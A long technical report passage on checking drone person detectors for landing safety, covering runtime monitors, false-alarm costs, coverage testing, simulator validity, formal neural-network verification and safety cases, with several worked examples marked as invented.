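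Measuring how often a monitor fails to catch a missed person takes many misses. By the zero-failure formula, a tester needs 299 independent misses, all of them caught, to show that fewer than one in 100 go uncaught. If the detector misses one person in 100, collecting them takes about 30,000 encounters. Testing the detector and monitor together against a limit of one uncaught miss in 10,000 encounters would also take about 30,000. Testers can save time by staging misses, for example with mannequins at dusk, but the result then applies only to the kinds of miss they staged.

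### Checking the flight conditions

The simplest monitors check whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built one for their air-taxi experiment. It accepted the person detector's output only when the drone was 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flying at no more than 10 metres per second, inside a permitted area, and with its camera within 10 degrees of vertical. These values came from the drone's sensors, with a terrain map used to convert altitude to height above ground.

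Six of the twelve flights broke at least one of the limits on height, speed or camera angle. People were marked by hand in 587 images chosen at random from the 6,993 recorded. The detector had a recall of 51% and a precision of 74% over all 587 images, compared with 87% and 96% over those taken within the limits.

Torens and colleagues don't report what share of the misses the monitor would have flagged, but their results imply a minimum. The detector found about 349 of the 684 marked figures and missed 335. Recall inside the limits was 87%, so even if all 349 detections were inside them, the detector missed at most 52 figures there. The monitor would therefore have flagged at least 84% of the misses.

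That figure is high because half of the flights were outside the limits. On a flight that stays inside them, these checks never raise an alarm, so they catch none of the 13% of people whom the detector still misses. The lower height limit is also a problem for landing, since every aircraft has to pass through the last 20 metres. An aircraft would have to finish checking the pad before then or use another detector below 20 metres.

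Darkness is the easiest dangerous condition to monitor. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an aircraft can measure ambient light, so a check that warns operators when it is too dark for the detector to work "costs almost nothing". In the earlier example, 78 of the detector's 100 misses happened in the dark, so a light check that always sounded in the dark would leave the other 22 uncaught.

Engineers would have to set the light limit separately for each detector, because some fail at higher light levels than others. The check should also measure the light directly or read the camera's exposure settings, because a camera that brightens its pictures automatically can hide the loss of light. Even then, the check could miss a person lying in deep shadow on a sunlit pad.

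### Recognising unfamiliar images

Other monitors compare each new image with the detector's training images. Torens and colleagues calculated the brightness, colour saturation, variety of grey levels, and amount of edges in every image. Their monitor rejects an image as out of distribution if its values were rare in training.

The monitor was tested on images from one flight with three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and grey levels barely changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, while it was at least 0.1 in the comparison images. A threshold between the two would have detected the blur every time. The number of people the detector missed through the tape was not reported, so the result shows that the monitor can detect blur, but not how many misses it would catch.

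In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress that a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. They therefore separate monitors that flag unfamiliar images from those that look for signs of an error inside the network or in its output.

Many monitors of this kind are weak at catching missed people because they check only the boxes that the detector reports. Dario and colleagues' monitor records the range of internal values that accompany correct detections, and rejects a reported box whose values fall outside it. If the detector reports no box, the monitor has nothing to check. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for laser-based detectors, makes the same point about confidence scores, since a missed object may leave no candidate box to score. When a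 landing system finds no runway, that alone shows that something is wrong, but finding nobody on a landing pad is normal.

### Predicting misses directly

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained specifically to predict when a YOLO model has missed a person. The monitor compares the YOLO model's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose network that learned from unlabelled images. It learns to convert the two sets of values into similar codes when the YOLO model found everyone and different codes when it missed someone. In use, a large difference between the codes triggers an alarm.

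The researchers tested their monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO. It gave a higher alarm score to a photograph with a missed person than to one without 92.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Three methods that look for unfamiliar images scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, so they were barely better than guessing at predicting misses in familiar kinds of photograph.

With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the YOLO model found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% across all the photographs. By the same calculation as for the landing flights, the monitor flagged photographs containing at least two-thirds of the missed people. In a separate collection of pictures taken in rain, snow and fog, recall rose only from 66.1% across all the pictures to 71.4% in the accepted ones, so the same calculation shows only that the flagged pictures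 contained at least 22% of the missed people.

This is the strongest of these results for missed people, but it may not hold at a landing pad. The COCO photographs all contain people, an average of about four each, so the monitor never had to distinguish an empty scene from one with a single missed person. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge adds significant computing time. They leave measuring the delay to future work.

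### Rules that people can read

A network that predicts another network's misses is as hard to explain as the detector itself. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a monitor that uses readable rules instead. It learned from 6,127 road images, each labelled with the weather, road type, time of day, measures of picture quality and whether a YOLO model had missed an object. The method sorted the images into ten fuzzy groups, meaning that an image can belong partly to a group. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable.

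Eight groups counted as reliable and two as unreliable. One of the unreliable groups was very dark, low-contrast pictures of city streets on clear nights. Engineers can prohibit operation in those conditions, as the researchers did.

They then tested the monitor on about 2,300 new images from the remaining conditions. The YOLO model missed a car directly ahead in about 0.5% of these, or roughly 11 images. The table gives the share of these dangerous misses each monitor caught, calculated from the published scores, and the share of all images it rejected needlessly.

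| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Readable fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

The fuzzy rules caught none of the dangerous misses. The neural network caught most of them, but it rejected three-quarters of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have done only slightly worse. With so few dangerous misses, the differences between monitors are uncertain. According to the study, there was little left for its monitor to catch once the worst conditions had been excluded. The rules are useful for deciding where a detector should operate, but this test gives no reason to rely on them to catch the remaining misses.

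### Repeated runs, second sensors and pilots

Uncertainty estimates measure how stable a network's answer is. Monte Carlo dropout, a common method, runs the network several times on the same image with different parts switched off at random. If the answers vary, the monitor raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the accurate versions of such methods are too slow for real-time use and that the fast ones are not reliable enough. Monte Carlo dropout also fails if every run misses the person.

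Consistency checks look for contradictions between a detector's results on successive images. If the detector reports a person in the first and third images but not in the second, the second result is probably a miss. Such a check can catch scattered misses, but it can't catch a person the detector misses in every image, because those results don't contradict each other.

A second sensor can reveal that the first camera may have missed a person. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that compares detections from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible miss, and another that checks a network's output against laser measurements. A thermal camera or laser scanner is especially useful over a landing pad because the pad, unlike a forest floor, is normally flat and empty. Anything warm or raised on the pad is therefore a reason to abort, even if the software can't tell what it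 is.

A human can also act as a check. In the design by Torens and colleagues, the pilot always sees the camera picture, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot therefore has to respond to alarms and also notice a person when neither the detector nor the monitor has reacted. Torens and colleagues did not measure how well pilots do the latter. A person who blends into the ground is hard for a pilot to see too, and the pilot has little reason to look harder when the screen shows no detections. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human can itself be hazardous when there is little time to react.

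### A still person in good light

Suppose someone in earth-coloured clothes, like the motionless person in Venkat and Anjali's flights, lies beside a landing pad at noon, and the detector never reports them. The checks described above would respond as follows:

- The height, speed, camera angle and light are all within limits, so the flight-condition checks stay quiet.
- The image properties hardly change. Torens and colleagues' detector works on images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, and a person covering 40 by 40 of these fills 0.13% of the picture. If they are a tenth darker than the ground, the average brightness falls by about 0.01%.
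- Repeated runs and successive images may all agree that nobody is there.
- A monitor trained on past misses might react, but only if its training included similar people, and nobody has shown that it works on almost empty aerial scenes.
- A thermal camera could reveal the person, unless the ground is about as warm as they are.

Rechecking the detector's low-scoring boxes could help catch a missed person if one of those boxes contains them. The ground computer in Venkat and Anjali's HERIDAL test recovered some misses this way. If the detector produced no usable box for the person, a different kind of sensor is the most promising of these checks.

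### What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the aircraft can then do something safe. Torens and colleagues propose disabling the automatic landing and handing control to the pilot. They had not yet connected their monitor to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test this response. They also leave open whether the system may rely on the detector again once conditions return to normal. If it may, an aircraft flying close to a limit could switch back and forth repeatedly. A warning before the aircraft reaches the limit would give the pilot more time.

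*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes search drones that compare recent images with the training images and monitor the detector's internal values. When the estimated uncertainty exceeds 90%, the drone descends. If missing someone in that area would be especially serious, it scans the area again immediately.

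In their example, descending reduced the uncertainty to about 75%, and they report that the search algorithm's accuracy rose to 99.8%, but they give no count of people found or missed. An algorithm that is right 99.8% of the time can't also have a 75% chance of being wrong, so the uncertainty value is evidently not a probability of error. Descending can also make detection worse if the detector learned from images in which people looked smaller. When another look isn't possible, as in darkness, the team can at least record the area as unsearched instead of empty.

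### What false alarms cost

False alarms add up over a landing approach. If a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of images and the errors are independent, it will reject at least one of 12 images in 46% of approaches to an empty pad. Requiring three alarms before aborting would reduce false aborts to 2% of these approaches, but the aircraft would also fail to abort more often when the classifier has missed a person.

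*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) found that runtime monitors can also make an emergency landing less safe. The system it tested looks for a place for a failing drone to land by parachute, away from roads, cars and buildings. It doesn't treat people as obstacles because the parachute slows the drone, so the results don't measure missed people. A network labels every pixel of a reduced image and proposes landing zones. The monitor then checks the zones in order of preference until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

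The researchers tested three checks on 70 city images taken from about 50 metres. The first runs the network again on the proposed zone at full resolution. The second also rejects a zone if the network's output is ambiguous between a safe and an unsafe label, and the third adds Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers scored each landing zone's hazard from 0 to 1 and defined the safety gain as how much the monitor lowered the chosen zone's score.

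| Checks used | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2 seconds |
| Full resolution and undecided labels | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 | 2 seconds |
| All three | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 | 36 seconds |

The full-resolution check caught the fewest unsafe zones but added the most safety. The stricter combinations rejected more good zones, so the drone may have to use a worse zone or open its parachute on the spot. With simulated motion blur, the full-resolution check rejected 94% of unsafe zones but also half of the safe ones, and the safety gain fell to 0.026. A stricter combination did help in one case, when adding the check for undecided labels raised the gain from 0.144 to 0.164 on images with altered brightness. Guerin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by its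 effect on the whole system.

### Balancing a detector and its monitor

A fault tree can help engineers choose how strict to make a monitor. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, used one this way for a simulated car. A YOLO model detected vehicles and pedestrians, while a monitor flagged unfamiliar images, in this case ones with heavy rain. Either could trigger the brakes. Both ran on the same small computer, so a slower monitor left less time for the YOLO model.

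Their fault tree has two top events. The car fails to brake for an obstacle if the detector misses it or responds too late, and the monitor also raises no alarm or raises it too late. The car brakes needlessly if either the detector or the monitor raises a false alarm. They treated a failure to brake as three times as severe as needless braking, and used a program to search for the image sizes and thresholds with the lowest total risk.

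Adding the monitor reduced the risk score from 0.6337 to 0.2104. Yuhas and Easwaran call this a 42.3% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 67%. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking. To make room for the monitor, the program shrank the detector's images from 192 to 160 pixels on a side. No combination was fast enough when the system had to process five images per second instead of four.

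The calculation assumes that, when both components answer in time, the monitor's alarms are independent of the detector's misses. It therefore uses the monitor's overall probability of staying silent in place of its probability of staying silent when the detector misses a person. As a result, the risk score depends on how often the monitor raises an alarm but not on whether its alarms coincide with misses, and an equally fast monitor that raised alarms at random at the same rate would get the same score.

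Real monitors may catch more or fewer misses than this assumption implies. Heavy rain can cause the detector to miss people and trigger the monitor at the same time, so the monitor would catch more misses. A person who blends into the ground may escape both, so the monitor would catch fewer. To find out, engineers have to count how often the monitor raises an alarm in encounters where the detector missed someone.

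## What can testing and formal verification show?

Tests can estimate how often a detector misses people in scenes like those tested, and can reveal situations where it fails. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a defined set. It can prove that a detector will still detect a particular person when the image changes slightly. But the detectors in the main verification competition are still far smaller than those that drones carry, and the proofs cover only small changes to individual images.

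### Three claims about one detector

Suppose a team reports three invented results for a landing detector:

- It found 970 of the 1,000 people in a set of test encounters.
- It found the person in a test of each of 144 combinations of height, light, posture and background.
- For one photograph of a person on a landing pad, no brightness change of up to 10% makes the detector lose them.

The sample result suggests a miss rate of about 3% in similar encounters, but the sample may not have included anyone lying on gravel at dusk. The coverage result shows that the testers tried that combination, though perhaps with only one person. The proof covers every brightness level within the limit, including levels nobody would have thought to test, but only for a single photograph.

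### How fast the combinations grow

Situation coverage is the share of listed situations that testers have tried. The list comes from dividing each relevant condition into a few values and combining the values. The last column of this invented example shows the number of combinations after each row is added.

| Dimension | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Under 10 m, 10–30 m, 30–60 m, over 60 m | 4 |
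| Light | Daylight, dusk, floodlight | 12 |
| Posture | Standing, sitting, lying | 36 |
| Background | Concrete, grass, gravel, snow | 144 |
| Clothing | Dark, earth-coloured, white, bright | 576 |
| Camera angle | Vertical, slightly tilted, strongly tilted | 1,728 |
| Cover | None, partial, almost complete | 5,184 |

At ten encounters a day, testing each combination once would take about two weeks for the first four dimensions and 17 months for all seven.

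Engineers can save time by testing every pair of values instead of every full combination. For the first four dimensions, 16 well-chosen tests are enough to include every posture on every background, every height in every light, and so on. These tests would expose a detector that always misses people lying on gravel, but might not expose one that misses them only at dusk.

Full coverage is also weak evidence if it rests on one test per combination. If a detector misses 30% of people in one combination, a single test there has a 70% chance of passing. To show that the detector misses fewer than 10% of people in each of the 144 combinations, testers would need 29 encounters without a miss in each, or 4,176 in total.

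The coverage percentage depends on which conditions engineers list as well as on which tests they run. If they leave out posture, 48 tests can cover every combination, but the same tests cover only a third of the combinations when posture is included. A large set of images can also leave most combinations untested. *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI*, by Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues, uses 1,924 drone images taken from heights of 4 to 70 metres. The images cover all four height bands in the table, but most of the people in them are on grass.

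### A drone in a simulated mine

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) of the University of York applied situation coverage to a drone that surveys an underground mine. They flew it in a simulator built from laser scans of a mine recreated in a laboratory. Their full description of the mine's conditions, which includes dust, moisture and methane, would produce thousands of combinations. They began with five yes-or-no questions: whether the route turns a corner, whether it has an obstacle on it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is dark, and whether a person is present. This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations.

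The software picks situations at random, flies the drone through them and records which of the 32 it has tried. It also logs any breach of two safety requirements: the drone must avoid all collisions, and when it detects a person within a set distance, it must slow down and avoid them. In one flight in total darkness, the drone turned a corner and hit a bar.

To find out whether these checks work, Proma and colleagues deliberately inserted three faults.

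| Inserted fault | What the drone did |
|---|---|
| It detects a person 3 seconds late | Failed to slow down |
| It receives a false collision warning every 20 seconds | Hit a wall |
| A navigation setting, the goal threshold, is too high | Went off course and collided before the next waypoint |

The checks caught all three chosen faults, so they can reveal faults of these kinds, but three are too few to estimate what share of unknown faults they would catch.

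None of the three faults was a complete failure to detect a person. Proma and colleagues chose the faults using guidewords from HAZOP, a method in which engineers ask what would happen if, for example, something came late or there were more of it than intended. The usual list of guidewords also includes "no", which would suggest a detector that never reports the person. But as worded, the requirement to slow down applies only after the drone has detected someone, so a drone that never detected the person could fly past at full speed without violating it. Testers could avoid this by basing the requirement on the person's true position, which is available in the simulator.

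The study also assumes that engineers have already tested the drone's components thoroughly. It therefore examines what the drone does with its detections more than how often it misses people.

### Do simulated misses match real ones?

In a simulator, testers can repeat the same landing at noon and at dusk, and let the aircraft land on a simulated person without hurting anyone. They also know where every simulated person is, so they don't have to rely on annotators, who can overlook people. But the results are evidence about real flights only if the detector misses simulated people in the same circumstances as real ones. Simulated people may stand out more clearly from the ground than real people do, and a simulated camera may lack the blur and automatic exposure of a real one.

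Equal miss rates don't show that a simulator is realistic. Suppose testers stage 200 encounters on real landing pads and recreate each one in the simulator, with these invented results:

| | Missed in the simulator | Found in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed in reality** | 2 | 18 |
| **Found in reality** | 18 | 162 |

The detector missed 10% of people in both the 200 real encounters and the simulated versions of them. But only 2 of the 20 real misses also occurred in the simulator, which is what chance would produce. Testers therefore have to compare the results encounter by encounter. If 16 of the 20 real misses had also occurred in the simulator, it would be useful for predicting misses in similar conditions. It might still be wrong in conditions too rare or dangerous to stage, which are often the reason for using a simulator.

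*Simulation Analysis of Exploration Strategies and UAV Planning for Search and Rescue* (2023) uses simulation to compare ways for drones to search an area. Its targets are everyday objects that the YOLO models were already trained to recognise, and it suggests retraining the detector on specialised images for real use. This is a sensible way to compare search routes, but it doesn't measure how often a drone would miss a person.

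If a classifier misses a person in simulation, testers can recreate the scene with a mannequin and soon find out whether the miss also happens in reality. Until real flights have shown that the simulator reproduces real misses, a successful detection in simulation is only weak evidence that the classifier will work in flight.

### Human vision as the standard

Testers who alter images also need to decide how much change a detector should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes using human vision as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions about what it shows, it shouldn't affect the software's either.

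They measure the size of a change with a score based on visual information fidelity (VIF), an established estimate of how much of a picture's quality remains after a change:

Δ = 1 − VIF

The score is 0 if the change is invisible to people or improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

To find how much alteration people could tolerate, the researchers showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. Some photographs were unaltered, while others had one of eight changes, such as blur, noise or artificial frost. The researchers looked for the value of Δ at which people's accuracy became significantly worse. This limit was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes.

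These limits lead to two requirements. Within the limits, the software must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Its answers must also stay the same after an alteration as often as they do after a barely visible one. Testers can check the second requirement with unannotated photographs because they don't need to know the right answers.

To check accuracy, testers draw photographs at random, alter each by a random amount within the limit, and compare the results. In one example, noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a common image classifier, by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper 95% limit for the loss is:

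0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 percentage points

ResNet50 fails because the rule requires this limit to be zero or less. A classifier with no measured loss would also fail, because some uncertainty always remains. A practical requirement for a person detector would need to allow a small loss.

Engineers can't apply the published limits directly to aerial images. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 in a second dataset of much smaller images, and people in aerial photographs are often small too. Hu and colleagues also tested classifiers on cars, so a drone maker would have to repeat the experiment with human participants, using images of people seen from the air.

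The requirement also leaves out people the detector misses in the original images. A detector that misses 25% of people both before and after a change meets the accuracy requirement. If a change makes someone too hard for humans to see, the detector is also allowed to miss them, even though the aircraft would harm them just as much.

### A proof about brightness

Formal verification can show that a detector will tolerate every change in a defined range. A typical property is that no brightness change within a given limit makes a detected person disappear. For a photograph x in which the detector finds the person, this means:

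S(x + b) ≥ τ for every b from −β to β

Here b is the amount added to the brightness of every pixel, and β is its limit. S is the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the person sufficiently, and τ is the confidence threshold. A proof covers every value of b within the limit, whereas a tester could try 100 values and still overlook one between them at which the detector misses the person.

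One counterexample disproves such a property. Narteni and colleagues show a HERIDAL photograph in which a detector finds the people, and a darker, noisier version in which it misses the person on the left. This disproves any property that allows that much darkening and noise together, though it doesn't show whether the darkening alone would have caused the miss.

To prove a property, verification tools calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a tiny network with a single pixel x, whose brightness can vary from 0.4 to 0.6. The network calculates two intermediate values and adds them to get the score:

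a = max(0, 2x − 0.6)

c = max(0, 1 − x)

score = a + c

Over this range, a is at least 0.2 and c is at least 0.4, so the score must be at least 0.6. If the threshold is 0.65, this bound is too low to prove that the network will keep detecting the person. But a is lowest when the pixel is darkest and c is lowest when it is brightest, so they can't both be at their lowest, and the score never falls below 0.8.

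The tool can get a tighter bound by splitting the brightness range in two. For brightness from 0.4 to 0.5, the score is at least 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. For brightness from 0.5 to 0.6, it is at least 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Both bounds are above 0.65, which proves the property.

In a large network, the calculated ranges can widen with every layer, and a tool may need an enormous number of splits. The winning tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) keeps these ranges narrower by tracking how each value depends on the input, not just its highest and lowest values. It splits the problem further where the ranges are still too wide. A tool may find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

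### Why box suppression makes proofs harder

A detector is harder to verify than a plain classifier. A classifier produces a fixed list of scores, so a verification tool only has to show that the right one stays highest. A detector produces many candidate boxes, and a change in brightness may alter which of them covers the person best.

*Detection as Regression* (2020) describes how non-maximum suppression works through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest. If two boxes score 0.70 and 0.69, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order and change which box the algorithm keeps. A verification tool has to account for every order that such changes allow, and ten boxes with similar scores could have up to 3,628,800 orders.

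Even if one box is proven to always cover the person, the detector's final output may not include that box. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) points out that non-maximum suppression can delete a box guaranteed to contain the object if a neighbouring box overlaps it heavily and has a higher score. The paper replaces suppression with a final step that preserves the guarantee.

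The overlap score (IoU) is hard to verify too, because the intersection and the union both change as a box moves. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates limits on IoU for a system that draws a single box around a runway, and leaves suppression and YOLO models to future work. Detectors without suppression, such as RT-DETR and *YOLO26* (2026), avoid deleting boxes at that step, but a tool still has to verify the rest of the network.

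### What the tools have proved

In 2024, *ROSAR*, a study of detectors for sonar images, called the verification of full-size detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases and searched for counterexamples instead. An annual competition shows the progress of verification tools since then. The table gives the winning tool's results on some of the 2026 tasks, from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

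| Network | Input | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign detector | Two varying numbers | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | About 1.2 million varying numbers | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Indoor-object classifiers | Images of 32 × 56 pixels | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 classifier | Up to 150,528 varying numbers | 18 | 0 | 0 |

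The YOLOv2 result is the most relevant to person detectors. The task dates from 2023, and the 2025 competition also used it. The network produces 845 boxes, and at least one must still predict the same object with a high enough score under every permitted change to the image. The proofs cover the boxes before non-maximum suppression, so suppression could still delete the correct box.

The network is also much simpler than the detectors on drones. Its designers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a far smaller network and trained it to resist altered images. Its whole input image is smaller than the 60-by-60-pixel person in the earlier HERIDAL example. A tile that Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut from the HERIDAL photographs has 388 times as many pixels as that input.

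Verification tools can handle much larger classifiers. The winning tool proved all 18 properties for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. These properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. For the Collins Aerospace network, whose input is as large as a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, the same tool proved no properties and found six counterexamples. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific failure to investigate.

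The changes in these tasks can be extremely small. For the indoor-object classifiers, examples include moving the camera by 0.01 millimetres or turning it by 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a hovering drone moves between two images.

Training a network to tolerate larger changes can make it less accurate on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues report results for small classifiers trained so that tools can prove their answers stable. One classifier, trained for changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the winning tool proved 66.0% of the classifier's answers both correct and stable. For a version trained for up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. If a person detector lost accuracy in the same way, it would miss more people, though the guarantees about those it found would be stronger.

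Verification tools can also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 94. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a score very close to the threshold may fall on the other side of it in flight. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

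Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers used an AI coding assistant to build the second-place tool in two months, and it proved 64 of the 72 YOLOv2 properties.

### Proofs about images, not about all people

Each of these proofs starts from a particular image and covers a limited set of changes to it. A proof that a detector will find a standing person at any brightness within 10% of the original doesn't cover the same person lying down, because changing the brightness can't turn one image into the other. To prove that a detector finds everyone, engineers would first need a precise definition of which images show a person, and nobody has one.

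The property also applies only to people the detector finds in the original photograph. If the detector misses 25% of the people in a test set, even a perfect verification tool can verify the property for only the other 75%.

Engineers can attempt the same proof for many photographs. If a tool proves the brightness property for 1,900 out of 2,000, they can estimate that it holds for about 95% of similar photographs. But this estimate again comes from a sample, so it depends on which people and places the photographs show.

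Engineers can also use a second network to generate the set of images to check. In one competition task, a network generates road scenes from five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The tool treats this generator and the network that estimates the distance as one network, and checks every scene that the generator can produce within small ranges of those numbers. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. A similar generator for people could cover many postures and backgrounds at once. Engineers would then have to show that its images include the real people whom the detector might miss, which is also difficult with a simulator.

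## What must a safety case show, and what do aviation regulators ask for?

A safety case for a person detector must show that the risk to people is acceptable where the aircraft will fly, which takes more than a low miss rate in tests. As of December 2026, the European Union's aviation requirements for machine learning are proposals, and the main industry standard is a draft. Europe's numerical limits for higher-risk drones are final, but they explicitly exclude machine learning.

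*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence, together with an argument that the evidence supports a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulations and standards already require safety cases for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control. Engineers often diagram them in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A fault tree has a similar shape, but it shows how harm could happen instead of supporting a claim that harm is unlikely enough.

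### A safety case for one landing detector

Suppose an operator wants its aircraft to land automatically in daylight on its own fenced pads, with a person detector as the only check for people. A short safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Top claim:** an automatic landing hits a person at most once in a million landings.
  - Someone is on the pad in at most one landing in 100. *Evidence: a year of recordings from cameras at the pads.*
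  - When someone is there, the aircraft fails to abort in at most one encounter in 10,000.
    - The detector fails to report the person in time in at most one encounter in 20,000.
      - The detector missed nobody in 60,000 test encounters. *Evidence: test records.*
      - **Most open to challenge:** the test encounters resemble real ones closely enough for the result to apply in use. *Evidence: a comparison of the people, pads and light in the tests with recordings from the pads.*
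    - The camera, the autopilot and the check that prevents landings in the dark together fail in at most one encounter in 20,000. *Evidence: hardware failure rates, software assurance and flight tests.*

The zero-failure formula gives 60,000 encounters for 95% confidence. Although the test records and the multiplication are easy to check, no one can fully check whether the tests resemble future landings. The operator can't avoid this problem by testing only on real encounters, because with someone on the pad in one landing out of 100, collecting 60,000 would take about six million landings. The testers therefore have to stage most encounters and choose the clothes, postures and places.

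Suppose the detector misses no one in 60,000 test encounters, but the testers never staged a person crouching beside a piece of equipment. If people are in that position in 1% of real encounters and the detector misses 10% of them, these misses alone amount to one encounter in 1,000. That rate is 20 times the detector's limit and would cause ten accidents per million landings.

Early experience in service might not reveal the problem either. A detector with a miss rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of making no misses in 1,000 real encounters, and it would take about 100,000 landings to have that many encounters. A better safeguard is to ask people outside the test team to stage encounters that the team hasn't thought of.

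### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while the developers build the detector. It mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, as person detectors do. Paterson and colleagues explain it with a detector for road signs. For the landing detector, the six stages might run as follows:

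1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the detector's role, the place where it will work and the hazards to which it can contribute. Here, it is the only check for people on a daylight landing, and a miss can lead to the aircraft landing on someone.
2. **Requirements.** They turn a safety requirement for the aircraft into one for the detector, and show that the two are equivalent. "Abort if a person is on the pad" might become "report anyone on the pad in at least 6 of the 12 images before the last safe moment to abort".
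3. **Data.** The example images take the place of a detailed specification, so engineers set requirements for them too. The training and test images might each have to include people lying down, with no flight in both sets.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose a network and a training method, and give evidence that these choices suit the safety requirements. They might justify a low confidence threshold by pointing out that a needless abort does little harm.
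5. **Verification.** Testers check the trained detector on images that it hasn't seen. If it often misses people on wet concrete, the engineers go back to add a requirement for wet pads and collect more images.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the detector still meets the aircraft's safety requirements once it is on board, where the camera vibrates and other programs share the computer.

Each stage has an argument pattern, a ready-made part of a safety case with blanks for the system's details. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. For example, an argument about road signs might assume that the objects have a standard design, which isn't true of people on a landing pad.

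AMLAS helps engineers show that the detector meets its share of the safety requirements. Those requirements come from an earlier analysis of the whole system's hazards, so AMLAS doesn't determine how many misses are acceptable.

SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a car simulator, has a complete published safety case that follows AMLAS. An aircraft developer could copy the structure of this safety case but couldn't use its test results as evidence about people seen from the air, because it covers road vehicles in a deliberately narrow set of conditions.

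### Linking a crash rate to a miss rate

*The missing link* discusses a road example in which engineers derive requirements for a car's detector from a requirement for the car itself. They start from the requirement that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive, among others, the requirement that the detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their actual position. The paper calls the example compelling but points out that it offers no general way to get from one requirement to the other.

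Its own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), connects the two with probabilities. The top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, on the assumption that the rest of the vehicle works as designed. Engineers then list the situations in which such errors could cause a crash, and the sequences of errors that would do so. A car waiting to turn left, for instance, might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle over several images and pull out in front of it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

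P(crash from a perception error) ≤ Σ P(situation) × P(dangerous errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors)

The sum covers every type of dangerous situation on the list. Engineers must also show that they have included every error that could be dangerous in each situation. On a landing pad, these errors would include missing a person and detecting a person but placing them outside the pad.

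The template then splits the probability of dangerous errors by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain. This invented example does so for a person on the landing pad.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Detector fails to report in time | Failures per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Low sun | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Rain | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
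| **All** | 100% | | **2.8** |

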